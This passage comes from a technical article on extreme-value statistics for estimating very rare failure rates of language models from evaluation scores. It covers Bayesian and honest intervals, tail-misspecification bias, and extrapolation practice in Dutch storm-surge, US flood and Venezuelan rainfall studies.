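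The correct way to find the chance of at least one failure in a billion queries is to calculate it for each posterior draw of p and average the results. This gives about 65%, compared with 63% from the plug-in estimate. Putting the posterior mean of p into the formula for a known p would wrongly make a failure practically certain. Uncertainty about the tail barely changes the chance of at least one failure, because about a third of the posterior has p so low that a failure is unlikely. It greatly increases the expected number of failures, because there could be thousands in the remaining cases.

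A credible interval is useful for judging which failure rates are still plausible. Its upper limit is less sensitive than the average to shapes far outside the range the scores support. Under the uniform prior, for example, limiting the shape to between −0.5 and 0.5, as some hydrologists do, would hardly change the upper limit, because the posterior probability of a shape above 0.5 is only about 0.2%.

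### Competing definitions of a return level

Return levels have the same problem. Several definitions of the level exceeded once in N years agree if the parameters are known but give different answers when they are uncertain. *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold* (Jonathan, Randell and colleagues, 2020) compared four definitions that ocean engineers use. The study simulated samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 exceedances with true shapes from −0.4 to 0.1 and estimated the 100-year level, with 100 events a year, so d was 10,000.

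| Definition of the 100-year level | Error with 100 exceedances |
|---|---|
| Level from the average shape and average scale | too low |
| Average of the levels from each pair of parameters | within about 5% for shapes from −0.4 to 0.05 |
| Level that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 1/100, averaging that probability over the parameters | too high, by about 20% at a shape of −0.1 |
| Level that the 100-year maximum stays below with probability 36.8%, averaging that probability over the parameters | too low, by more than any other |

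The last two definitions differ for the same reason that the average of p overstates the chance of at least one failure. A few heavy-tailed parameter pairs strongly affect the probability of an exceedance in one year. Over 100 years, those pairs make an exceedance nearly certain, so making their tails even heavier adds little to the probability. Jonathan and colleagues prove that the level based on the yearly maximum is always at least as high as the one based on the 100-year maximum.

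The ranking also depends on the error measure. With 100 exceedances and shapes between −0.4 and −0.1, the definition based on the yearly maximum had the smallest error in the exceedance probability. But for shapes below −0.2, its level was above the true upper limit of the distribution, so the true exceedance probability was zero and the error in its logarithm was infinite. Jonathan and colleagues consider the average of the levels the best overall, though it does not do well on every measure. Their simulations used the scatter of maximum likelihood estimates rather than draws from a posterior, so the error sizes may not carry over to a Bayesian analysis.

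They also show that averaging levels fails for long extrapolations. If even one parameter pair has a positive shape larger than the true one, the ratio of the average level to the true level eventually grows without limit. In the running example with the uniform prior, the posterior mean of the one-in-a-billion level is infinite, because the level grows roughly as 10^(7γ) while the posterior density at large shapes falls only as a power of γ. A simulation would still return a finite number, which would depend on the largest shapes drawn.

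With the uniform prior, the posterior predictive probability equals one in a billion at a level of about 330, compared with a plug-in level of 16.1. A developer who needs p at a fixed failure level can avoid choosing between definitions by working with p directly. Jonathan and colleagues similarly recommend, for offshore structures, carrying all the uncertainty through to the probability of structural failure instead of first summarizing sea conditions by return levels.

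### Coverage in large samples

A 95% credible interval may not have 95% coverage. For tail models, statisticians have only recently proved that coverage approaches 95% as the sample size grows. *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) treats the threshold method for independent observations, and two papers from 2025 extend the theory to dependent data.

The proofs show that the posterior approaches a normal distribution as k grows. Its center approaches the maximum likelihood estimate and its spread depends only on the likelihood, so the influence of the prior vanishes. For independent data, the credible interval then matches the usual confidence interval and has the same coverage. For exceedances over a threshold, Carl and colleagues keep the usual requirements of a shape above −1/2 and negligible bias. They also require dependence between observations to fade as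 the time between them grows, and the prior to meet mild conditions, which many informative, vague and data-dependent priors satisfy. For a return level, ln d must be small compared with √k.

In the running example, ln d is 16.1 and √k is 10, so the last condition fails. The upper limits in the table of priors differ by a factor of 5,000, which also shows that 100 exceedances are too few for the prior's influence to vanish.

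The likelihood above treats the exceedances as independent, so the posterior is too narrow when they come in clusters. Carl and colleagues widen the posterior around the maximum likelihood estimate until its spread matches the sampling error, which they estimate from how exceedances cluster in blocks of the data. They also correct return levels for the error in the threshold.

They tested this on 5,000 simulated series from each of several models, with 1,000 to 4,000 observations and 25 to 400 exceedances per series. The table shows how often the intervals contained the level that one observation in n exceeds.

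| Simulated series | Ordinary credible interval | Corrected credible interval | Symmetric confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, shape 1 | 42% to 46% | 77% to 92% | 41% to 72% |
| Autoregressive with moving average, shape 0.5 | 47% to 57% | 87% to 94% | 51% to 74% |
| ARCH, a model of volatile prices, shape 0.49 | 74% to 80% | 90% to 95% | 67% to 82% |

In the worst case, ignoring the dependence reduced coverage by more than half. The correction recovered most of the loss, and coverage generally improved with longer series.

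Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, prove the corresponding results for block maxima. The prior on the shape must be continuous and positive at the true value, and must exclude shapes below −1/2 and shapes that are very large compared with the number of blocks. The priors on location and scale may depend on the data. In their simulations with 360 to 10,800 observations, strong dependence and a true shape of 1, symmetric 95% credible intervals for the level that one observation in n exceeds had coverage of 88% to 93%, compared with 77% to 90% for symmetric confidence intervals.

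Much of that advantage did not come from the prior. The paper also tested a confidence interval that draws parameters from a normal approximation and converts each draw into a level, much like the shortcut of Glotzer and colleagues. For this model, its coverage was about the same as the credible intervals'.

Both sets of simulations stop at a tail probability of 1/n. At that probability, d equals k in the threshold simulations, so d is at most 400. The simulations provide no evidence about coverage at d = 10^7.

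### Priors from experts and from other data

A prior can also come from real knowledge about the tail. The classic example is Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn's 1996 analysis of extreme rainfall, which Northrop and Attalides cite as a case where the prior supplies expert information. Other analysts base the prior on general experience with the quantity, such as records from many rivers.

Few experts have an opinion about a shape parameter, but they may have one about levels, and two levels determine the shape. Let A be how far above the threshold the level with d = 100 lies, and B the same distance for d = 10,000. The return-level formula gives

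B/A = (10,000^γ − 1)/(100^γ − 1) = 100^γ + 1.

If an expert thinks B is twice A, the shape is 0. A ratio B/A of 2.6 means a shape of 0.1, and a ratio of 1.6 means a shape of about −0.1. Asking the expert for a plausible range of ratios gives a prior with a spread. The expert has to be fairly precise, because changing the ratio from 2 to 2.6 changes the estimated failure rate in the running example by a factor of several hundred.

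In the block-maximum paper, Carl and colleagues use a mild version of such a prior for daily losses on the MSCI World stock index from 2000 to 2024. Earlier studies of financial returns usually found heavy tails with a finite variance, which means a shape between 0 and 0.5. Their prior is a normal distribution centered at 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.4, cut off below −0.5, so about half of its probability lies between 0 and 0.5. They estimate the loss exceeded on one day in 1,000. The 5,217 days of data should contain about five such days, so the analysis does not extrapolate beyond the sample. In the running example, this prior would be nearly flat over the shapes consistent with the scores, so it would do little to lower the upper limit.

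### How much of the answer comes from the prior

The main objection to Bayesian intervals extrapolated this far is that the prior determines the answer. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish a shape parameter of 0 from one of 0.2, and that difference changes p by a factor of thousands. A developer who wants a low upper limit can get one by choosing a narrow prior. Someone who reads only the interval could mistake it for a result of the test, although the test contributed little to it.

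The alternatives also make assumptions about the shape. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, which fixes the shape at zero. This is equivalent to a prior that puts all of its probability on zero, so no set of scores could change the shape, however heavy its tail. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 carries as much information about the shape as 400 exceedances, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 carries as much as 10,000, so fixing the shape is equivalent to infinitely many exceedances. Profile likelihood doesn't fix the shape, but its upper limit is thousands of times higher than the estimate.

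The objection is therefore right that the data do not justify a narrow interval, but it applies at least as strongly to a fixed shape as to a normal prior centered on zero. With the normal prior, readers can at least see the width and challenge it. Replacing a fixed shape with a prior whose standard deviation is 0.05 raises the upper limit from 20 to 400 per billion. A developer who reports 20 per billion is claiming to know the shape much more precisely than to within 0.05, and needs evidence for that from outside the 100 scores, such as fits to much larger sets of queries for similar behaviors.

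## Errors the interval does not count

Profile likelihood, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals all treat the generalized Pareto curve as exact above the threshold, although real scores usually only approach that form. The intervals do not include the resulting error, and scoring more queries does not reduce it unless the analyst also raises the threshold.

### Normal scores with an exponential fit

Suppose the risk scores follow a standard normal distribution, but the developer does not know this. As in the running example, the developer scores 10,000 queries, keeps the top 100 and fits an exponential tail. The failure level is 5.998, which a score exceeds with probability one in a billion.

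The top 1% of normal scores lie above 2.326. On average they pass it by φ(2.326)/0.01 − 2.326 = 0.339, where φ is the normal density, so a typical sample gives a fitted scale of about 0.339. The estimate is

p̂ = 0.01 · exp(−(5.998 − 2.326)/0.339) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

which is 200 times too high. The exact interval for an exponential tail runs from 2.1 in 100 million to 1.5 in a million, so its lower limit is 21 times the true probability. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the developer would expect between about 60 and 3,900 failures a day, and two or three would happen. Over repeated samples, this nominal 95% interval would contain the truth about 2% of the time.

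More queries make the coverage worse. With 100,000 queries and 1,000 exceedances, the interval shrinks to between 1.0 and 3.8 in 10 million, and its lower limit is 100 times the true probability.

The fit goes wrong because the log probability of a normal tail falls faster farther out. The local scale of a tail is the distance over which its log probability falls by one unit. It is constant for an exponential tail, but for the normal distribution it shrinks from 0.375 at the threshold to 0.162 at the failure level. The fit extends the slope near the threshold out to the failure level, where the real slope is more than twice as steep.

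This is hard to detect from the 100 scores. A likelihood ratio test of the exponential against the generalized Pareto distribution would reject the exponential in only about one sample in seven.

The table shows typical results for the same 10,000 normal scores at three thresholds, in failures per billion. The true value is 1.

| Threshold | Exceedances | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
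| Top 10% | 1,000 | 4,700 | 2,500 to 8,700 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 200 | 21 to 1,500 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 27 | 0.016 to 6,500 |

The top-10% row is the narrowest interval and the worst. Only the top-0.1% interval contains the truth, and it spans more than five decades.

Here the error is on the safe side, because the fitted tail is heavier than the real one. If the real tail is heavier than the fitted one, the fit underestimates the probability. In the running example, the fit gives 1 failure per billion, with an exact interval of 0.037 to 20. If the true shape were 0.1 and the true scale 0.9, the exceedances would have the same average as the fitted curve, but the true probability would be about 350 per billion, 17 times the upper limit the developer would report. Even with a true shape of 0.035, the true probability would be 19 per billion, just below the upper limit.

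Fitting the shape as well does not remove the bias, but changes it from the exponential fit's overestimate of the risk to an underestimate on the same scores. With normal scores and a threshold at the top 1%, the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape approaches about −0.089 in large samples. The fitted tail then ends at 6.48 and gives the failure level a probability of about 3 in 10^13, which is about 3,000 times too low.

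With 100 exceedances, the interval from the flexible fit is wide enough to contain the true probability anyway, but this stops being true as the sample grows. With a million queries and normal scores, there are 10,000 exceedances, and the upper limit in a typical sample is about 2 in 10 billion, a fifth of the true probability. Only about one interval in seven would contain the true probability.

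### The bias term in the theorems

The theorems behind these intervals deal with this error by assuming that it vanishes. Let U(t) be the level that one draw in t exceeds. The second-order condition that Litvinova and Silvapulle use says that, for large t,

U(tx) − U(t) ≈ a(t) · [(x^γ − 1)/γ + A(t) · H(x)].

With t = n/k and x = d, the part without A(t) is the return-level formula, and a(t) is the scale. The part with A(t) is how far the real tail departs from the generalized Pareto curve. The function A(t) shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, roughly like t^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative. If ρ is near zero, the tail approaches its limiting form very slowly.

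The theorems then require √k · A(n/k) to go to zero. This product is the bias of the fitted shape measured in standard errors, since the bias is of order A(n/k) and the standard error is about 1/√k. If an analyst keeps the threshold at the top 1% and collects more data, A(n/k) stays fixed while √k grows, so the product grows too, as it did for the normal scores above.

For a normal distribution, A(n/k) is the rate at which the local scale changes as the score rises. At the top 1% it is −0.127, so with 100 exceedances √k · A(n/k) is −1.27. At the top 0.1% it is still −0.082, because the magnitude of A(t) falls only like 1/(2 ln t). It would fall to a tenth of its value at the top 1% only at a threshold that about two scores in 10^18 exceed, which no evaluation set can reach.

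The same quantity determines what a fitted shape estimates. Belzile and Davison explain that the best approximation at a finite threshold has a shape that depends on the threshold, and that maximum likelihood estimates tend to be closer to this shape than to the limiting one. For normal scores, the limit is zero. The fitted value of −0.089 describes the tail near the threshold well enough, but the local shape has risen to −0.026 at the score exceeded with probability one in a billion. Belzile and Davison conclude that extrapolations far beyond the data will inevitably be biased.

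Any remaining bias grows with the extrapolation distance, because near a shape of zero the effect of a shape error on ln p grows with (ln d)². An error of 0.01 changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.3 after three decades and 3.7 after seven. If the analyst estimates the shape, the interval widens at the same rate, so the bias stays a constant number of standard errors. If the analyst fixes the shape at zero, the half-width grows only with ln d, so the bias eventually exceeds it. An error of 0.035 in an assumed shape, too small to detect in 100 scores, therefore produces a bias at least as large as the interval's half-width at seven decades.

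One response is to estimate the bias and subtract it. In *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities* (1997), Peter Hall and Ishay Weissman proposed a nonstandard bootstrap for judging the accuracy of the tail approximation from the data. Methods that also fit the second-order term are well developed for generalized Pareto extrapolation. But this term is harder to estimate than the shape parameter because it is a small discrepancy that fades at an unknown rate. The corrected estimate also still depends on an assumption about the tail beyond the data, which now has to follow the second-order formula.

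### How far a straight line can be extended

Plotting the level q(y) against y = ln(1/p) shows the limit more directly. For an exponential tail, the curve is a straight line. An exponential extrapolation follows the tangent to the curve at the threshold, where y = y₀ (4.6 in the running example), out to the target at y = 20.7. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* (Albert, Dutfoy and Girard, 2020) shows that the error is the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. This remainder is approximately (y − y₀)² q″(y₀)/2, so it grows with the square of the distance from the threshold and with the curvature of the tail.

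The same authors had given an exact condition for block maxima in *Etude de l'erreur relative d'approximation des quantiles extrêmes* (2017). With blocks of m observations, the tangent touches the curve at y₀ = ln m. Let τ = ln(1/p)/ln m, the ratio of the target's distance to the tangent point's distance on the y scale. The relative error of the estimated level goes to zero exactly when

(τ − 1)² · K(ln m) → 0, where K(y) = y² q″(y)/q(y).

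Blocks of 100 queries and a target of one in a billion give τ = 9/2 = 4.5. Whether this value is acceptable depends on the limit of y·q′(y)/q(y), the percentage by which the level q(y) rises when y rises by 1%. The condition divides the distributions with a limiting shape of zero into three groups.

| Limit of y·q′(y)/q(y) | Example | When the error vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | exponential | for any τ |
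| any other finite value | normal (1/2) | only if τ approaches 1 |
| infinite | lognormal | only if τ approaches 1 fast enough |

All of these distributions have the same limiting shape, so even a developer who knew for certain that γ = 0 would not know whether extrapolating over seven decades is safe.

For the middle group, the paper also gives the size of the remaining error. For a normal tail at τ = 4.5, the formula gives a level about 30% too high, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error if the target moves further out in proportion. The exponential fit to the normal scores puts the one-in-a-billion level at 7.8 instead of 6.0, which is also 30% too high.

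The formula also gives the farthest extrapolation that keeps the error within a chosen limit. If the developer accepts a 5% error in the level, a normal tail allows τ up to about 1.9. Starting from the top 1% of scores, this reaches a probability of about 2 in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 queries would already contain about two scores that high, so extrapolating adds almost nothing.

*Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation*, a study for the French power company EDF, built a rule of this kind. The rule estimates the curvature from the highest observations and gives the longest return period for which the error stays under a chosen maximum. EDF needs levels with return periods of a hundred years or more to design structures against floods, storms and droughts. For the flow of the Rhône, the rule greatly limited the extrapolation.

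The 2020 article also covers Weissman's estimator, which uses the tangent to ln q instead of q. For tails that are heavy in the technical sense, its error behaves the same way over the whole class. It can have a smaller error than the exponential fit for some distributions with a limiting shape of zero, which are not heavy-tailed in that sense. Choosing between the two means guessing which scale makes the tail straighter.

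Simple fits have an advantage when the extrapolation is short. In the winning entry to the EVA2025 Data Challenge, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025) estimated the probability of extreme rainfall events that occurred at most once in the data. Their paper, *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, argues that such scarce data call for a simple, robust model, and they fitted an exponential distribution. Events that rare are near the edge of the sample, where a small error in the shape parameter matters little and not estimating it usefully reduces the variance. This argument weakens with each further order of magnitude of extrapolation.

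### A condition aimed at very rare events

The usual theory assumes that the tail approaches a generalized Pareto curve when the target is a fixed number of times rarer than the threshold. In a long extrapolation that number, d, keeps growing, and the assumption alone implies little about what happens. Statisticians normally add a condition on the speed of convergence, but de Valk (2013) argues in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* that such conditions rule out far more than they seem to.

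His example is the requirement that, for a shape of zero, the error of the approximation shrinks faster than 1/ln t. This forces the level to grow in proportion to ln(1/p) as p approaches zero, which excludes the normal, the lognormal and every Weibull-like distribution whose level grows at a different rate. If the true shape is positive, the generalized Pareto approximation is already adequate by his criterion, which compares errors in the logarithm of the level.

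He proposes an alternative assumption instead of a stronger version of the old one. On the scale y = ln(1/p), it says that for large y

ln q(λy) − ln q(y) ≈ g(y) · (λ^θ − 1)/θ,

where g(y) is a scale and θ is a new shape parameter. The resulting curve is the log-generalized Weibull tail, or log-GW tail. The normal distribution has θ = 0, the lognormal 1/2 and power laws 1. The difference is in what the analyst multiplies. The generalized Pareto curve has to hold when the rarity is multiplied by d = 10^7. The log-GW curve has to hold when the number of decades is multiplied by λ = 4.5, and the theory covers any fixed λ. In de Valk's setting, the target probability is between two fixed powers of 1/n, both smaller than 1/n. One in a billion is n^(−2.25) when n = 10,000.

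Extrapolating further comes with a weaker guarantee. Under the basic assumption, the ratio of the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities goes to 1, but the ratio of the probabilities may not. At one in a billion, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of about 8. De Valk proves that the ratio of the probabilities converges to 1 only by adding a condition on the speed of convergence, so the problem returns in a milder form. The assumption also excludes tails that have a generalized Pareto limit with a negative shape, because they cannot have a log-GW limit.

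He simulated samples of n observations, with n from 32 to 65,536, and estimated the level exceeded with probability 1/n², using 1,000 samples of each size. For each method he chose the number of exceedances that gave the smallest error, which no analyst could do with real data. For lognormal data, the generalized Pareto estimates settled at a fixed distance above the true level as n grew. For normal data they were too low, although the estimated shape converged quickly. The log-GW estimates were much closer in both cases. For two heavy-tailed distributions, the methods had similar bias, but the log-GW estimates varied more in small samples.

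At the sample size of the running example, the new model still underestimates the one-in-a-billion level. De Valk's estimator uses three order statistics. If the highest is the level exceeded by the top 0.1% of scores, the others are at the top 3.2% and the top 17.8%. Given the exact normal levels at those points, with no sampling error, the estimator puts the one-in-a-billion level at 5.3 instead of 6.0, and a normal score exceeds 5.3 about 57 times in a billion. De Valk notes that the bias for normal data vanishes slowly. *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit*, his later paper with Juan-Juan Cai, presents another estimator based on the same tail, which uses the Hill estimator. It describes the bias of the generalized Pareto tail in such applications as potentially severe.

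### Intervals that allow for a wrong curve

An interval is honest over a class of distributions if its coverage is at least 95% for every distribution in the class, at the sample size actually used. The simplest way to construct one is to widen the usual interval on each side by the largest bias that any distribution in the class could cause.

Suppose the analyst is willing to assume that A(t) is never larger than t^ρ, and takes this as the bias of the fitted shape. The bias is then (k/n)^|ρ|, and it equals the standard error 1/√k when k = n^(2|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)). This gives a sensible number of exceedances, and the half-width for the shape becomes (1.96 + 1)/√k. For 10,000 queries:

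| Assumed ρ | Exceedances | Honest half-width for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 460 | 0.14 |
| −1/2 | 100 | 0.30 |
| −1/4 | 22 | 0.64 |

The ordinary half-width with 100 exceedances is 0.196, so allowing for bias makes the interval 1.5 times as wide at ρ = −1/2 and more than three times as wide at ρ = −1/4. The analyst has to choose ρ, because 100 scores can hardly determine it, and the width depends on that choice about as strongly as a credible interval depends on its prior.

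This construction still relies on a formula for how the tail behaves beyond the highest score. A more cautious class limits how sharply the tail can bend. In the running example, suppose the exponential fit is exactly right up to 5.2, where the highest score is likely to be, and that beyond 5.2 the local shape can take any value between −c and c. The worst cases are the tails that bend as sharply as the limit allows from 5.2 to the failure level at 16.1.

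| Limit on the local shape, c | Lowest p, per billion | Highest p, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,600 |
| none | 0 | 55,000 |

These ranges do not include sampling error. Every tail in the table matches the fit exactly where scores are likely to fall, so no test on the evaluation set could tell them apart. Including the uncertainty in the scale raises the upper limit for c = 0.1 from 34 to about 250 per billion. The exact interval that assumes an exponential tail throughout has an upper limit of 20 per billion.

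Another approach is to consider all distributions within a certain distance of the fit and report the highest failure probability among them. A common distance is relative entropy, the average log-likelihood advantage of an alternative distribution over the fit when the alternative is true. If the limit is 0.0192 per exceedance, 100 exceedances from an alternative at that limit would favor it by 1.92 log-likelihood units on average, the same cutoff that the profile interval uses.

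In the worst case within this distance of the fitted exponential, about 0.2% of the exceedances lie beyond the failure level. The failure rate is then 21,000 per billion, about twice the profile limit of 9,000. A sample of 100 exceedances would contain only 0.2 such scores on average, so seeing none is weak evidence against the worst case.

This bound falls only slowly as the failure level moves farther out. If the level were moved until its fitted probability was one in 10^12, a thousand times smaller, the bound would fall only from 21,000 to about 12,500 per billion. The worst-case share beyond a level is roughly the allowance divided by the distance to that level in units of the scale, as in a tail with a shape of 1. An analyst who relies on this bound therefore gains little from a failure level far beyond the highest score, although such a level is the main reason to expect failures to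 be rare.

### When nothing is assumed about the tail

Without any restriction on the tail, we can still compute a finite interval for p, but it is no better than the bound from counting failures. Take any distribution of scores with a negligible failure rate, and replace one draw in 10,000 with a score above the failure level. The failure rate is now about one in 10,000, but 37% of evaluation sets of 10,000 queries will contain none of the replaced draws and will look exactly like samples from the original distribution.

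A method with 95% coverage for every distribution can miss the new failure rate in at most 5% of samples from the new distribution. It would exceed that limit if it missed the rate in more than 0.05/0.37 = 14% of samples from the original distribution. So at least 86% of its intervals from the original distribution must include a failure rate of one in 10,000, even when the true rate is one in a billion or zero, and however quickly the observed scores thin out. The 3/n bound of 3 in 10,000 is therefore within a small factor of the best possible upper limit. For a language model, the replaced draws could be a rare kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack.

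A return-level interval with 95% coverage for every distribution would have to extend to infinity in almost 95% of samples or more. This is because replacing two draws in a billion can move the one-in-a-billion level to any score, and about 99.998% of evaluation sets would contain none of the replaced draws.

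## Long extrapolations in hydrology, sea defence and program timing

Engineers have to choose the height of a dike even though no data can confirm a fitted tail far beyond the highest observation. Several fields routinely act on such extrapolated probabilities, but they rarely rely on the fit alone. Some add data from other places or periods, some use physical limits, and others cap extrapolation at a stated probability, below which they no longer treat a fitted curve as credible.

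### Dutch storm surges

About 40% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. In the early 2000s, official policy required the probability of a flood to be at most 1 in 10,000 per year, but sea-level records covered little more than a century. Van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004), in *Improving 10^4-year surge level estimates*, fitted a block-maxima distribution to the highest surge of each year at Hoek van Holland. A surge is the height of a high tide above its astronomically predicted level. Every yearly maximum enters the fit, so d is 10,000.

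Their 95% interval ran from 2.92 m to 6.44 m. The lower limit was about the height of the largest surge on record, in the flood of February 1953. They knew of no physical process that would keep surges below the upper limit.

To narrow the interval, they used archived seasonal forecasts from a European weather center. These forecasts run for six months, far past the two weeks in which weather is predictable, so each one is effectively a separate sample of possible weather. Together, the forecasts supplied 1,569 simulated years. *Estimating return periods of extreme events from ECMWF seasonal forecast ensembles* (Van den Brink, Können and colleagues, 2005) applied the same method to the Rhine, whose dikes had to withstand the discharge with a return period of 1,250 years.

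| Quantity | Years of data | Return period divided by years of data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-year surge, m | 117 observed | 85 | 3.78 | 2.92 to 6.44 |
| 10,000-year surge, m | 1,569 simulated | 6 | 3.96 | 0.84 wide |
| 1,250-year Rhine discharge, thousand m³/s | 100 observed | 13 | 14.3 | 12.2 to 20.1 |
| 1,250-year Rhine discharge, thousand m³/s | 1,569 simulated | 0.8 | 15.7 | 14.5 to 17.1 |

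The intervals shrank by factors of four and three, roughly the square root of the increase in data. This gain is real only if the simulated storms resemble actual ones. The evidence for that is good for surges, where the simulated level exceeded about once a year was within a centimeter of the observed one. For the Rhine, the researchers tuned a constant to match that level, so the agreement is not evidence that the simulated storms are realistic. The forecasts also cover only the climate of 1987 to 2004, and their grid is too coarse to represent extreme showers and gusts.

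The simulated years also allowed a direct estimate of a failure probability. The sea dike at Petten fails when the sea level plus 0.3 times the wave height exceeds 7.6 m. The estimated return period of failure was 10,000 years, which matched the design standard.

A century of observations can also miss a whole type of storm. An older and simpler climate model produced 7,540 years of surges at Delfzijl, in the north, with signs of a second population of very intense storms. Van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh (2005), in *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records*, concluded that the 10,000-year wind speed estimated from a hundred-year record is always a lower limit, because such a record can never exclude a second population. The later forecast data contained no sign of one up to return periods of about 1,000 years. But a type of storm that occurs once in 10,000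 years on average would be missing from 1,569 simulated years about 85% of the time, even if the model could produce it.

Simulation also shows how much an extrapolated estimate depends on which century was observed. In *The reliability of extreme surge levels*, Van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh split 5,336 simulated years into 46 records of 116 years and fitted each separately. The estimated 10,000-year surges ranged from 4.5 to 17 m, although every record came from the same simulated climate.

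Dutch standards have since become stricter. De Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, give limits on coastal flooding of once in 5,000 to once in a million years, depending on location. Waves can cause a flood at a lower water level, so designers need water levels with return periods of 10 million years or more. The fit uses the highest 1.2% of high tides, or about eight a year, which makes d about 85 million. This is a slightly longer extrapolation than in the running example.

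For many years, the official estimate of the 10,000-year water level at Hoek van Holland had a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.9 m. Designers respond to that much uncertainty by building higher than the estimate requires. De Valk and van den Brink object that this is expensive and requires a reliable measure of the uncertainty, which short records do not provide.

Their alternative estimates the tail's shape from about 8,000 simulated years, and its scale and location from up to 140 years of tide-gauge measurements. A weather model may make every storm somewhat too weak, but an error that only shifts and stretches the values doesn't change the shape, and a century of measurements is enough to correct it. As evidence, they compare two climate models whose storms clearly differ in scale but whose average shapes differ by only 0.026. The simulated shapes were also compatible with the measured ones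 at five of the six tide gauges. The exception was Delfzijl, on a small estuary where the surge model performs differently at high levels.

They then add an error for the simulation itself, which the bootstrap would otherwise omit. From the difference of 0.026 they derive a standard deviation of 0.018 for the shape γ, convert it to the parameter of the curve they fit, and randomly perturb the shape in each bootstrap replicate. They call this assessment crude because it compares only two models. The simulation error still accounts for most of the uncertainty in wind stress, the force that drives the surges, because 8,000 years of data leave very little sampling error.

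For the 10-million-year water level, the extra data alone could have reduced total uncertainty by a factor of about 7.6. After accounting for the error of the simulation and of the short measurement records, the reduction was a factor of 2.4 on average. The method also uses a generalized Weibull tail, which is closely related to the log-GW tail that de Valk proposed for very rare events. Compared with a generalized Pareto fit to measurements only, the extra data and the new tail together reduced uncertainty by a factor of 5.1.

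Estimating the shape parameter from simulations also keeps a single flood from determining the result. The 1953 water level raised earlier estimates of the shape parameter. In the new fit, that level has a 14% chance of occurring in 132 years, so it is not an outlier.

### Caps in American flood guidance

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams, wrote a procedure in 2004 for drawing flood hazard curves down to an annual probability of one in 100 million. These curves plot a flood's peak flow or volume against its probability per year. Their range depends more on what users need than on what the data support. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) for dam owners call for a range wide enough to support the organization's decisions.

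*Flood hazards*, a web page of principles from a Bureau of Reclamation workshop, puts the floods that typically matter for a dam's failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, and labels anything rarer as extrapolation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats 1 in 10,000 as the current consensus limit for flood estimates. The credible range is shorter for estimates from one river gauge. According to USGS's *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020), extending a single gauge's record below 1 in 1,000 already produces large uncertainties.

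With a century of yearly maxima, these limits correspond to return periods of 10 and 100 times the length of the record, or d of 1,000 and 10,000. A curve drawn to 1 in 100 million has d = 10^8, and four of its eight decades lie beyond the cap of 1 in 10,000. Estimates within the cap can still be imprecise, as with the Dutch surge, whose interval at 1 in 10,000 was 3.5 m wide.

According to the guidance, pooling rainfall and streamflow data across a region and adding paleoflood records extend the credible range the most. Paleofloods are ancient floods that geologists reconstruct from traces such as sediment. A paleoflood record can cover thousands of years, so estimating the 1-in-10,000 flood requires much less extrapolation.

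American engineers long designed for very rare floods without using probabilities. They calculated a Probable Maximum Flood, a single extreme event near the limit of what is physically plausible, and designed for it. The NRC notes that nobody has quantified how conservative such estimates are, either physically or probabilistically. FERC now treats the Probable Maximum Flood as one of a nearly infinite number of outcomes. The Bureau's principles forbid assigning a yearly probability to it, so it cannot serve as the end point of a hazard curve. It gives a designer an upper limit for the flood, but no estimate of how often a slightly smaller flood will occur.

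### The 1999 rainfall in Venezuela

In mid-December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the coast of Vargas, in Venezuela. The landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recount that Stuart Coles and Luis Pericchi later fitted the yearly maxima up to 1998 and obtained a return period of about 18 million years for such an event. Although they made this estimate after the disaster, it shows what a standard method would have predicted beforehand.

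The single-day record, set on 15 December 1999, was 410 mm. The earlier generalized Pareto fit, to 216 exceedances in data up to 1998, had a shape parameter of 0.109. Extending that curve to 410 mm gives d of about 180,000. The table shows how the return period depends on the shape parameter when the scale parameter is adjusted to fit the same data.

| Shape | Return period of 410 mm in a day |
|---|---|
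| 0 (exponential tail) | about 900 million years |
| 0.109 (the estimate) | about 31,000 years |
| 0.262 (two standard errors higher) | about 650 years |

All three shapes are compatible with the 216 exceedances. An analyst who assumed an exponential tail would have called the event impossible, although the whole interval did not exclude it. Belzile and Davison note that more sophisticated models also gave much more reasonable risk estimates.

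Other records contained warning signs. In February 1951, before the daily series began, 282 mm of rain reportedly fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days, and a neighboring mountain station recorded 529 mm in one day. An analysis that pooled the stations would have included a value higher than the one that was nearly impossible under the single-station fit.

Including the disaster in the data overstates the risk if analysts treat the sample as an ordinary one. They returned to the Maiquetía record because of the disaster, so the sample ends with its largest value. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by assuming that data collection would have stopped on the first day with more than 282 mm. They tested whether the median of the 50-year maximum could exceed 410 mm. With the ordinary profile likelihood, the p-value was 0.095 without the correction and 0.019 with it. The 1999 event therefore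 still looks unusually bad under the corrected analysis, even for the worst day in 50 years.

### Checking fits against large climate ensembles

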